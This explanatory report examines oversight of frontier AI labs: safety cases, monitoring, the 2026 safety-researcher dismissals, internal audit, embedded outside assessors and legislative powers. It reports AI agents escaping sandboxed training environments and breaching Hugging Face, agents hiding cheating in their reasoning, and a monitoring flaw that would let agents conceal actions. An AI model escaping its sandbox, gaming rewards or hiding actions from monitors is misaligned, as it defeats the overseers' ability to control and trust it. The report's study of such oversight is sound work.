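In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is less predictable than an aircraft's. Jasmine Wang, who co-led the safety case programme, was among three employees OpenAI fired in October, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain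 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

A safety case for ExploitGym in June could have cited OpenAI's successful tests of its isolated environment and reached the wrong conclusion. The team had seen contrary evidence in late May, but the people writing the case could have used it only if they had known about it. Safety cases therefore need a rule that anyone who sees contrary evidence must send it to the people responsible for the case, and that the work stops until they have dealt with it.

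OpenAI has begun to write such rules. Its incident plan will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert also reverses June's default, when the run continued because nobody found a sufficient reason to stop it.

OpenAI rebuilt its training environments to work offline as well, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*. When it had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, the models found new paths to the internet, so the company still needs to monitor activity inside the environments.

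### The replay test

By October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of its coding agent, Codex. To test the monitors, it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

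OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it, as the Spanish-language site Diario TI points out. OpenAI had also used findings from the investigation to improve its monitoring, so the replay partly tested the monitoring on events the company had already studied. It is also unclear which moment the replay counts from. In the technical report's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the first breach, so the replay may count from a later escape.

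An early alert also achieves nothing if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did in June. The escape on 20 September, which happened during live training, provides better evidence. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents were back on the internet.

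### Choices that no person reviews

People see only a tiny part of what these monitors examine. Ellis (2026) reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that an earlier system checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and sent about 1,000 to human reviewers, or fewer than one in 10,000. Many of the sessions sent to reviewers came from deliberate tests. In the current system, models read other models' work and investigate anything suspicious, and staff usually hear about a case only if an automated investigator escalates it.

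Models may also learn to hide misconduct if training penalises them whenever a monitor catches it. OpenAI has seen agents keep cheating while concealing it in their reasoning. It therefore leaves the training reward unchanged when a monitor flags misconduct. This removes one incentive to hide, but training can still reward some of the flagged behaviour.

Agents are taking over more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so some caution is warranted, but even half that share would be a large change in six months.

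Suppose a researcher who used to set up five experiments a day now supervises ten AI agents that each set up 20. Spending two minutes on each of the 200 experiments would take her almost seven hours, so she will probably read a few and ask another model to check the rest.

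## Safety staff as a check on management

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, citing the *New York Times*, repeated this account in a letter to Sam Altman, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. If the account is accurate, the two employees had noticed roughly the weakness that later hid the attack from OpenAI, but they could not correct it themselves and could only tell people who could.

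### What safety staff can and cannot do

Safety researchers usually learn about problems first, because they run the tests and read the results. Under a safety framework, executives also need reports that few other people could write. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gives safety staff real authority over questions on which management has no firm view. They have much less when executives have already set a launch date. OpenAI fitted its safety testing of GPT-4 Omni into a week to meet a May 2024 deadline, despite employees' concerns, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

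Researchers who lose an argument can refuse to do the work, resign or go public. All three can hurt a company that competes for a small number of specialists. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies give way to such pressure partly because they fear their staff will see them as "the bad guys". Researchers who resign can speak more freely, but they no longer see the test results, and the colleagues who stay lose an ally.

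Safety staff do not control their own budgets, have no vote on releases, and have no protection against being removed from their posts. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning, as NBC Los Angeles reported in *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI said he would still work on safety, and there may have been a good reason for the move. But executives who can reassign the head of a safety team at any time can get past his objections without overruling him.

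### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its 2023 computing power, which would be only 4% of the total if the company's computing power grew fivefold. Even so, *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

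Leike and Sutskever left that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and distributed its work across the company. Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were willing to delay releases that did not yet meet OpenAI's safety standard. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures among people known for their concerns about AI safety. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the eight over alleged leaks.

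That summer, Jason Kwon assured senators that OpenAI would keep the 20% promise. He described it as a commitment to safety-related research over multiple years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. OpenAI could therefore count work by many teams towards the 20%, which made the promise easier to keep and harder to check.

Spreading safety researchers across a company can keep them closer to daily work than a separate team would be, and a researcher who sits with the engineers may improve a model before it needs testing. But a separate team with a leader and a promised budget can tell when it has not received its share. Leike could complain about the shortfall because OpenAI had promised the resources and his team was the obvious group to receive them.

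### Exit agreements

Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Employees who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. The *New York Times* reported that he had expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

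Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. A threat to take back equity can deter criticism even if the company never carries it out, and nobody can count the criticisms it prevented.

OpenAI cancelled the terms that month for current and former employees, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could still penalise staff for speaking to regulators. The company replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to do so.

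Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements with departing staff. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, and Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October. California has since passed a law protecting some AI employees. Researchers who resign today therefore risk less by speaking out, though current employees can still lose their jobs for it.

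### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

The Journal's fullest account, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* in Hindustan Times, begins with a disagreement about model design. In the summer of 2026, employees at several AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less, leaving less for monitors to check. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with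 a director and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September, *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

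In its first statement, OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as Common Dreams reported in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 9 October, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, in a statement reproduced by Financial Express. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" with a number of violations, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

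The researchers had published a letter the day before and described their dismissals in separate posts on X. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's post at length, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni's account of his final call.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
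|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules for an unprecedented investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | Senior people supported his work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details |
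| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source for *The Information*, whose article they say undermined their work on limiting unmonitorable designs. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them. They also say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to *The Information*.

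Some of OpenAI's comments are hard to reconcile with the reasons the researchers say they heard. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang having access to the email. She may have meant that OpenAI objected to how Wang used it, but she did not say so. She also said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

### Who responded

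The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because they regarded all three as responsible for overseeing safety. None seems to have replied publicly. The statement of 9 October came from OpenAI's research leaders, who agreed that the industry should keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and promised to continue working with outside assessors.

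Management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so the group could hardly have judged the matter independently. The Safety and Security Committee was better placed to do so. It has no stated role in employment disputes, but it learns less if safety staff are afraid to speak to it, so it would have good reason to ask for the investigation file. The public does not know whether it did.

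The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI has kept working with METR, which it named as one of four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers regard the terms as a retreat from what Altman had promised.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led the House members' letter of 29 October. It contained 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. The members also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no answer seems to have become public. As members of the minority party, they could not compel one. According to *Anticipating the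 Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), that will change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power. The researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI, although a lawsuit might force the company to produce its evidence.

### What outsiders cannot establish

OpenAI has not published its findings, so nobody outside the company can establish whether the three broke a rule, what information was involved, or why it dismissed them instead of giving them a warning.

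OpenAI's account is plausible. Model designs are valuable secrets, and even Anthropic, which gave METR "employee-like" access in October, told its staff not to share model architectures. An employer may also have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details. But the people OpenAI dismissed had pressed for more outside scrutiny, two of them had helped investigate its worst known incident, and it gave them no written reasons. The disappearing messages are not conclusive. Korbak calls them basic security practice, and their deletion would have removed evidence in his favour as well as evidence against him.

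The researchers do not claim to know OpenAI's motive for certain. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni later wrote that part of him hoped it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked there, for allegedly leaking information (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In a podcast interview that June, he said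 he had received a formal warning after sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

Two episodes do not prove that OpenAI targets safety researchers, because it may dismiss people in other departments for leaks without anyone noticing. But safety researchers are more exposed than most staff to accusations of leaking because they often work with outside experts. If the rules on what they may share are vague, a manager who looks through their messages will probably find something to object to.

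Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and frightened employees rarely identify themselves. An anonymous survey, like the one Boeing gave its authorised representatives in 2016, would provide better evidence. Fear could spread even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who do not know which messages Korbak was dismissed for cannot tell which of their own are safe to send.

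### Reporting channels

Employees can also report concerns formally. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and a published policy on raising concerns. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can use that policy to report a suspected violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report noncompliance anonymously to the responsible scaling officer. It promised them protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about the officer to one or more directors. The officer's regular reports to the board on substantial cases and overall trends give directors some information from outside launch briefings, though an executive still selects and summarises it.

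Google and Meta have hotlines for all kinds of misconduct. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

Much less is known about whether anyone uses these channels. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late, among other lapses, but did not say whether it learned of them from an employee's report. The publicly known warnings, such as Sutskever's memorandum and the employee's question about Microsoft's test in India, mostly went through other channels. Companies could publish how many reports they receive and how many lead to a change, though a low number of reports could mean either that little goes wrong or that few employees trust the hotline.

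Hotlines also work better when someone has broken a rule. An employee can report that a team skipped a required test, and an investigator can check. It is harder to report an experiment that seems unwise but breaks no rule, and OpenAI's monitoring gap before July may have been a problem of that kind.

In a June 2024 open letter, a group of current and former AI employees asked for stronger protection. They wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight, NBC Los Angeles reported.

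### When staff act together

An AI company can easily dismiss one researcher but not most of its staff. OpenAI's employees used this leverage in 2023 to bring back Altman. Transformer noted that Leike, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed the employees' letter, although Leike called on the board to resign. So the safety researchers who opposed management most openly the following year were a small minority in a workforce that had just defended its chief executive.

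In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang signed the letter, and she and her colleagues say she coined the term "pacing" for this kind of slowdown.

By mid-September, Altman and Dario Amodei had both endorsed the idea, but the letter was probably only part of the reason. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had appeared in late August. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had found it alarming, then resigned with a public warning about human extinction, and his resignation got far more attention than most. The letter also asked for something executives could support with little sacrifice, since a slowdown that applies to everyone does not put any one company behind.

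The employees who wanted Altman back made a more specific demand, and winning it protected the value of their shares. Staff who refused to work on a particular training run would put that value at risk. Employees are therefore probably easier to organise against a threat to the company than against a profitable project.

Google's employees have helped to stop a project they thought harmful and to remove a body that might have questioned others. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. A year later, another petition helped to end the company's outside council on AI ethics.

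Employees may also lose some of this leverage as AI agents take over more of the research. An executive who can replace part of a team with agents has less reason to worry about a petition from its members.

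## Internal audit and outside assessors

OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test because an employee stopped one of them after a meeting. Boards can't count on encounters like that. Nearly everything directors know about a company comes from the managers they oversee, and Delaware law lets them rely on that information. Boards in other industries reduce this dependence with internal auditors who do not answer to the company's managers. AI developers have been slow to do the same, but since September 2026 some have let outside researchers in.

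### Three lines

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the "three lines" model, which Schuett (2022) applied to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. The first line is the people who run the work and manage its risks day to day, such as research leads. The second is specialists in risk or compliance, who help those people but also monitor and challenge them. Both lines belong to management, while the third, internal audit, reports to the board.

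Suppose a company has a rule that safety tests must finish before it releases a model. The research lead schedules the tests and waits for the results. A risk team checks that she tested the right version, and objects if someone tries to launch early. Some months later, an internal auditor picks ten past releases and checks whether each launched after the last test result came in. He finds that two models launched while tests were still running, because a vice president had approved exceptions by email. He tells the board about the two launches and warns that a vice president can waive the rule without anyone else knowing.

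The auditor needs complete records and a way to reach the directors without going through the vice president. He does not have to judge whether either model was dangerous. He would probably find lapses like Anthropic's in 2024, when it completed evaluations three days late.

The model is popular but poorly tested. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit by itself is slightly stronger. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers whose units had been audited perceived a greater decline in risk than other managers did. However, an audit could reassure managers without reducing the actual risk.

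Critics object that the model gives a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". JPMorgan's 2012 losses fit this description, since many people could see that traders were breaking their limits and nobody made them sell. Risk specialists may also not realise that they see only what the people running the work choose to show them, and so give the board an incomplete picture.

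### Auditors for AI developers

In 2022, the big technology companies seemed to have internal audit units, but smaller research companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind did not appear to have adopted the three lines of defense model. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that such companies should have internal audit. Auditors could identify safety practices that do not work and give directors a more accurate view of the risks. They could also take whistleblowers' reports, which under Anthropic's 2025 policy would normally go to an executive.

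Schuett concedes that audits add friction and that senior managers can capture the auditors. An auditor who hopes for a management job, or whose budget depends on the finance chief, has reason to soften findings. The value of an audit also depends on whether the auditor can recognise a practice that isn't working. For example, an auditor who checked only the paperwork would have passed every waiver that let the space shuttle fly with damaged seals.

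*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), compares three things auditors could examine. Audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of danger, but need scarce specialists and soon go out of date as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, rely more on ordinary IT skills. Audits of governance, including who can override a safety committee, cost the least and stay valid longest.

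A simple audit could have been useful at OpenAI, which did not monitor its agents' reasoning in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who listed every activity involving powerful models and checked which were monitored could have reported the gap without predicting what the agents would do.

How often to audit is harder to settle. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company audited once a year might release three between audits. More frequent audits take more of the safety staff's time. Gomez and colleagues favour different schedules for different subjects and a mixed team, with an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head of audit could see the most sensitive material and show the specialists only what they need.

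The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to assign responsibility for assurance, but lets them choose how to provide it. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. SaferAI's low scores for risk governance, which includes audit, are consistent with this finding.

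### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which resembles the three lines model. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company promised to:

- run controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking
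- "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

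The promise of an internal team, as worded, does not require the team to be independent of management, so a company could give the job to risk staff who report to the chief executive. The board committee could also have less freedom at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director on the committee.

Still, the accord commits six competitors to the principle that a board should hear from people who check management's work. It also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the signatories would find it awkward to call such a law unworkable. The clearest results so far concern outside evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit when they signed the accord.

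### How outsiders got inside

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly through remote access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, with access to a version without guardrails and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. An evaluator with this kind of access can learn a lot about a model but little about how the company uses it, and readers cannot tell what the company would have refused to approve.

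METR and Redwood Research then tried a closer arrangement, each sending one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in its monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

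The three researchers on the separate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies place outside evaluators, known as embedded assessors, inside their laboratories, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, with "employee-like access".

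Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the assessors could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. That is a real risk, especially when one organisation assesses several competitors, but some of those secrets matter for judging how dangerous a model is.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, sets out the terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing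 what it covers. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This could matter as much as the laptops, because an outsider often does not know which document to ask for. The exclusion of model architecture is a more serious limit, because a model's design can determine how much of its reasoning monitors can read.

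Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Employee-level access also gives the evaluators as much to read as an employee has. Anthropic chooses which evaluators to invite, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator. It does require them to be independent, for example by not owning its shares or accepting its funding, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports.

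Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with four research organisations. The table draws on the terms quoted by thezvi, and on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

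| Assessor | Questions, and who sets them | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims to test | Six people for four months. Code, training data and unreleased models, for agreed models and periods | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
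| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run | No announced end date. Intermediate versions of the model, and records of training and monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough, within an agreed scope | Six weeks. Selected models, test results and safety case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
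| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers correct unwanted behaviour | No announced end date. "Deep access" to models and systems | General lessons and findings as the work progresses |

METR has the most freedom to choose what to look for, though only within one training run. It may also assess OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, but the two had not agreed on the scope. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

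Apollo has the most detailed rules on conversations. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The confirmation rule would keep rumours out of the reports, but an employee who shared bad news would have to expect OpenAI to find out who they were.

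### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The agreements give assessors much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in the NPR report that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. But OpenAI's description of Transluce's work mentions access to researchers, so the number may be higher. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, notes that METR had asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

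The missing messages matter because, before the Hugging Face break-in, different people at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem. An assessor who could read internal discussions might have put the parts together, but one who could interview only pre-approved researchers would have had to know already to ask for the on-call staff who let the run continue in June.

thezvi points to another omission, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An internal auditor would probably start there. Transluce's planned second assessment, about eight weeks in early 2027, comes closest, because it will include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

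In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says they will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement, quoted by ITPro, that the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. This is plausible because the accord requires only that an independent evaluator assess the controls.

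But Altman promised more than the accord requires. The lack of standards explains why the terms differ between assessors, but Anthropic still gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI's terms compare well with those in Anthropic's lowest tier, where evaluators need permission to publish. OpenAI had no legal duty to put four credible organisations to work on serious questions, and it did so, but it has not given any of them employee-like access.

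### Reporting without a veto

None of these assessors can stop a training run or a release, and companies have carried on after unfavourable reviews. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*, and Anthropic released the model anyway. A company can also avoid an unwelcome report by not inviting one. Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

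Assessors have had more visible success with problems that are easy to fix. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found that affected its working safeguards, although the evaluators have not verified this. A company has much more reason to fix a flaw in its monitoring when an assessor points it out than to cancel a profitable model because an assessor finds the evidence of its safety unconvincing.

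An assessor can also change what directors know. If management calls a model safe and an outsider with access to the same records disagrees, the board at least learns that there are two views. The disagreement could also matter in court, because directors breach their duty of oversight if they consciously ignore warnings, and it is much easier to prove that they had a warning if an assessor sent them one in writing.

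An outside assessment can limit a company's decisions only if the report reaches the directors while they can still act on it. The White House Accord gives a board committee the right to receive such reports, but Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, slightly longer than the estimated interval between major models. A company could solve both problems by agreeing to pause work after a written warning from an assessor until the board's committee has replied. The assessor would still have no veto, but executives could not go ahead before the directors had heard the objection.

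## Authority, information and independence: internal bodies and legislatures compared

A company could agree to pause work whenever an outside assessor warned its directors, but it could later cancel the agreement. A legislature could impose the same rule on every developer in its territory, and any developer that disliked the rule would have to obey it, leave or persuade legislators to change it. But legislatures act slowly, and most legislators know less about a new model than its most junior tester does.

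### What a statute can do that a committee cannot

When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training, nobody outside the company could hold it to the original promise, whereas a company cannot withdraw from a statute. Legislators can back their rules with fines or prison terms, let injured people sue, and set up an agency to handle the details. They can also regulate companies that have no trust or safety committee. An internal body has authority only over its own company, so if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halted a release, a competitor could still launch a similar model.

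Congress could not halt a release immediately, because a bill must pass both the House and the Senate and the president must sign it. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto. Congress used to write laws that let a single chamber cancel an executive decision by vote, but the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

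Congress can pass a law aimed at one product. In April 2024, after years of argument, it gave TikTok's Chinese owner about nine months to sell the video app or lose the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after it suspected that the model had reached the company's highest danger rating.

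Congress also has less hold over companies than over government agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, a guide for members and their staff, describes how Congress usually controls agencies. It can cut an agency's budget, let its legal authorisation expire, refuse to confirm its leaders or, in extreme cases, impeach them. The chief executive of an AI company does not need the Senate's approval, and the company does not need public money unless it depends on government contracts. A committee that is unhappy with the chief executive can investigate and embarrass him, and it can threaten a new law.

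Legislators can partly overcome their slowness by giving an agency the power to approve products before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices, and by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 that use AI or machine learning, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong because companies must submit evidence before they sell a device and the agency can recall it afterwards. These devices are mostly narrow systems, such as programs that help to read X-rays, and none of them used generative AI. The FDA's record therefore shows that a legislature can create a working veto over some AI products, but not that an agency could judge a general-purpose model equally well.

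### Subpoenas and sworn testimony

Nearly all congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to testify or hand over documents. The Constitution does not mention this power, but the courts have inferred it from the power to make laws. In the 1920s, the Senate subpoenaed Mally Daugherty, a banker who held no public office, while investigating his brother Harry, the attorney general. Mally refused to appear, and the Senate had him arrested. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that Congress cannot legislate wisely without information. By the same reasoning, a committee can summon the head of an AI company.

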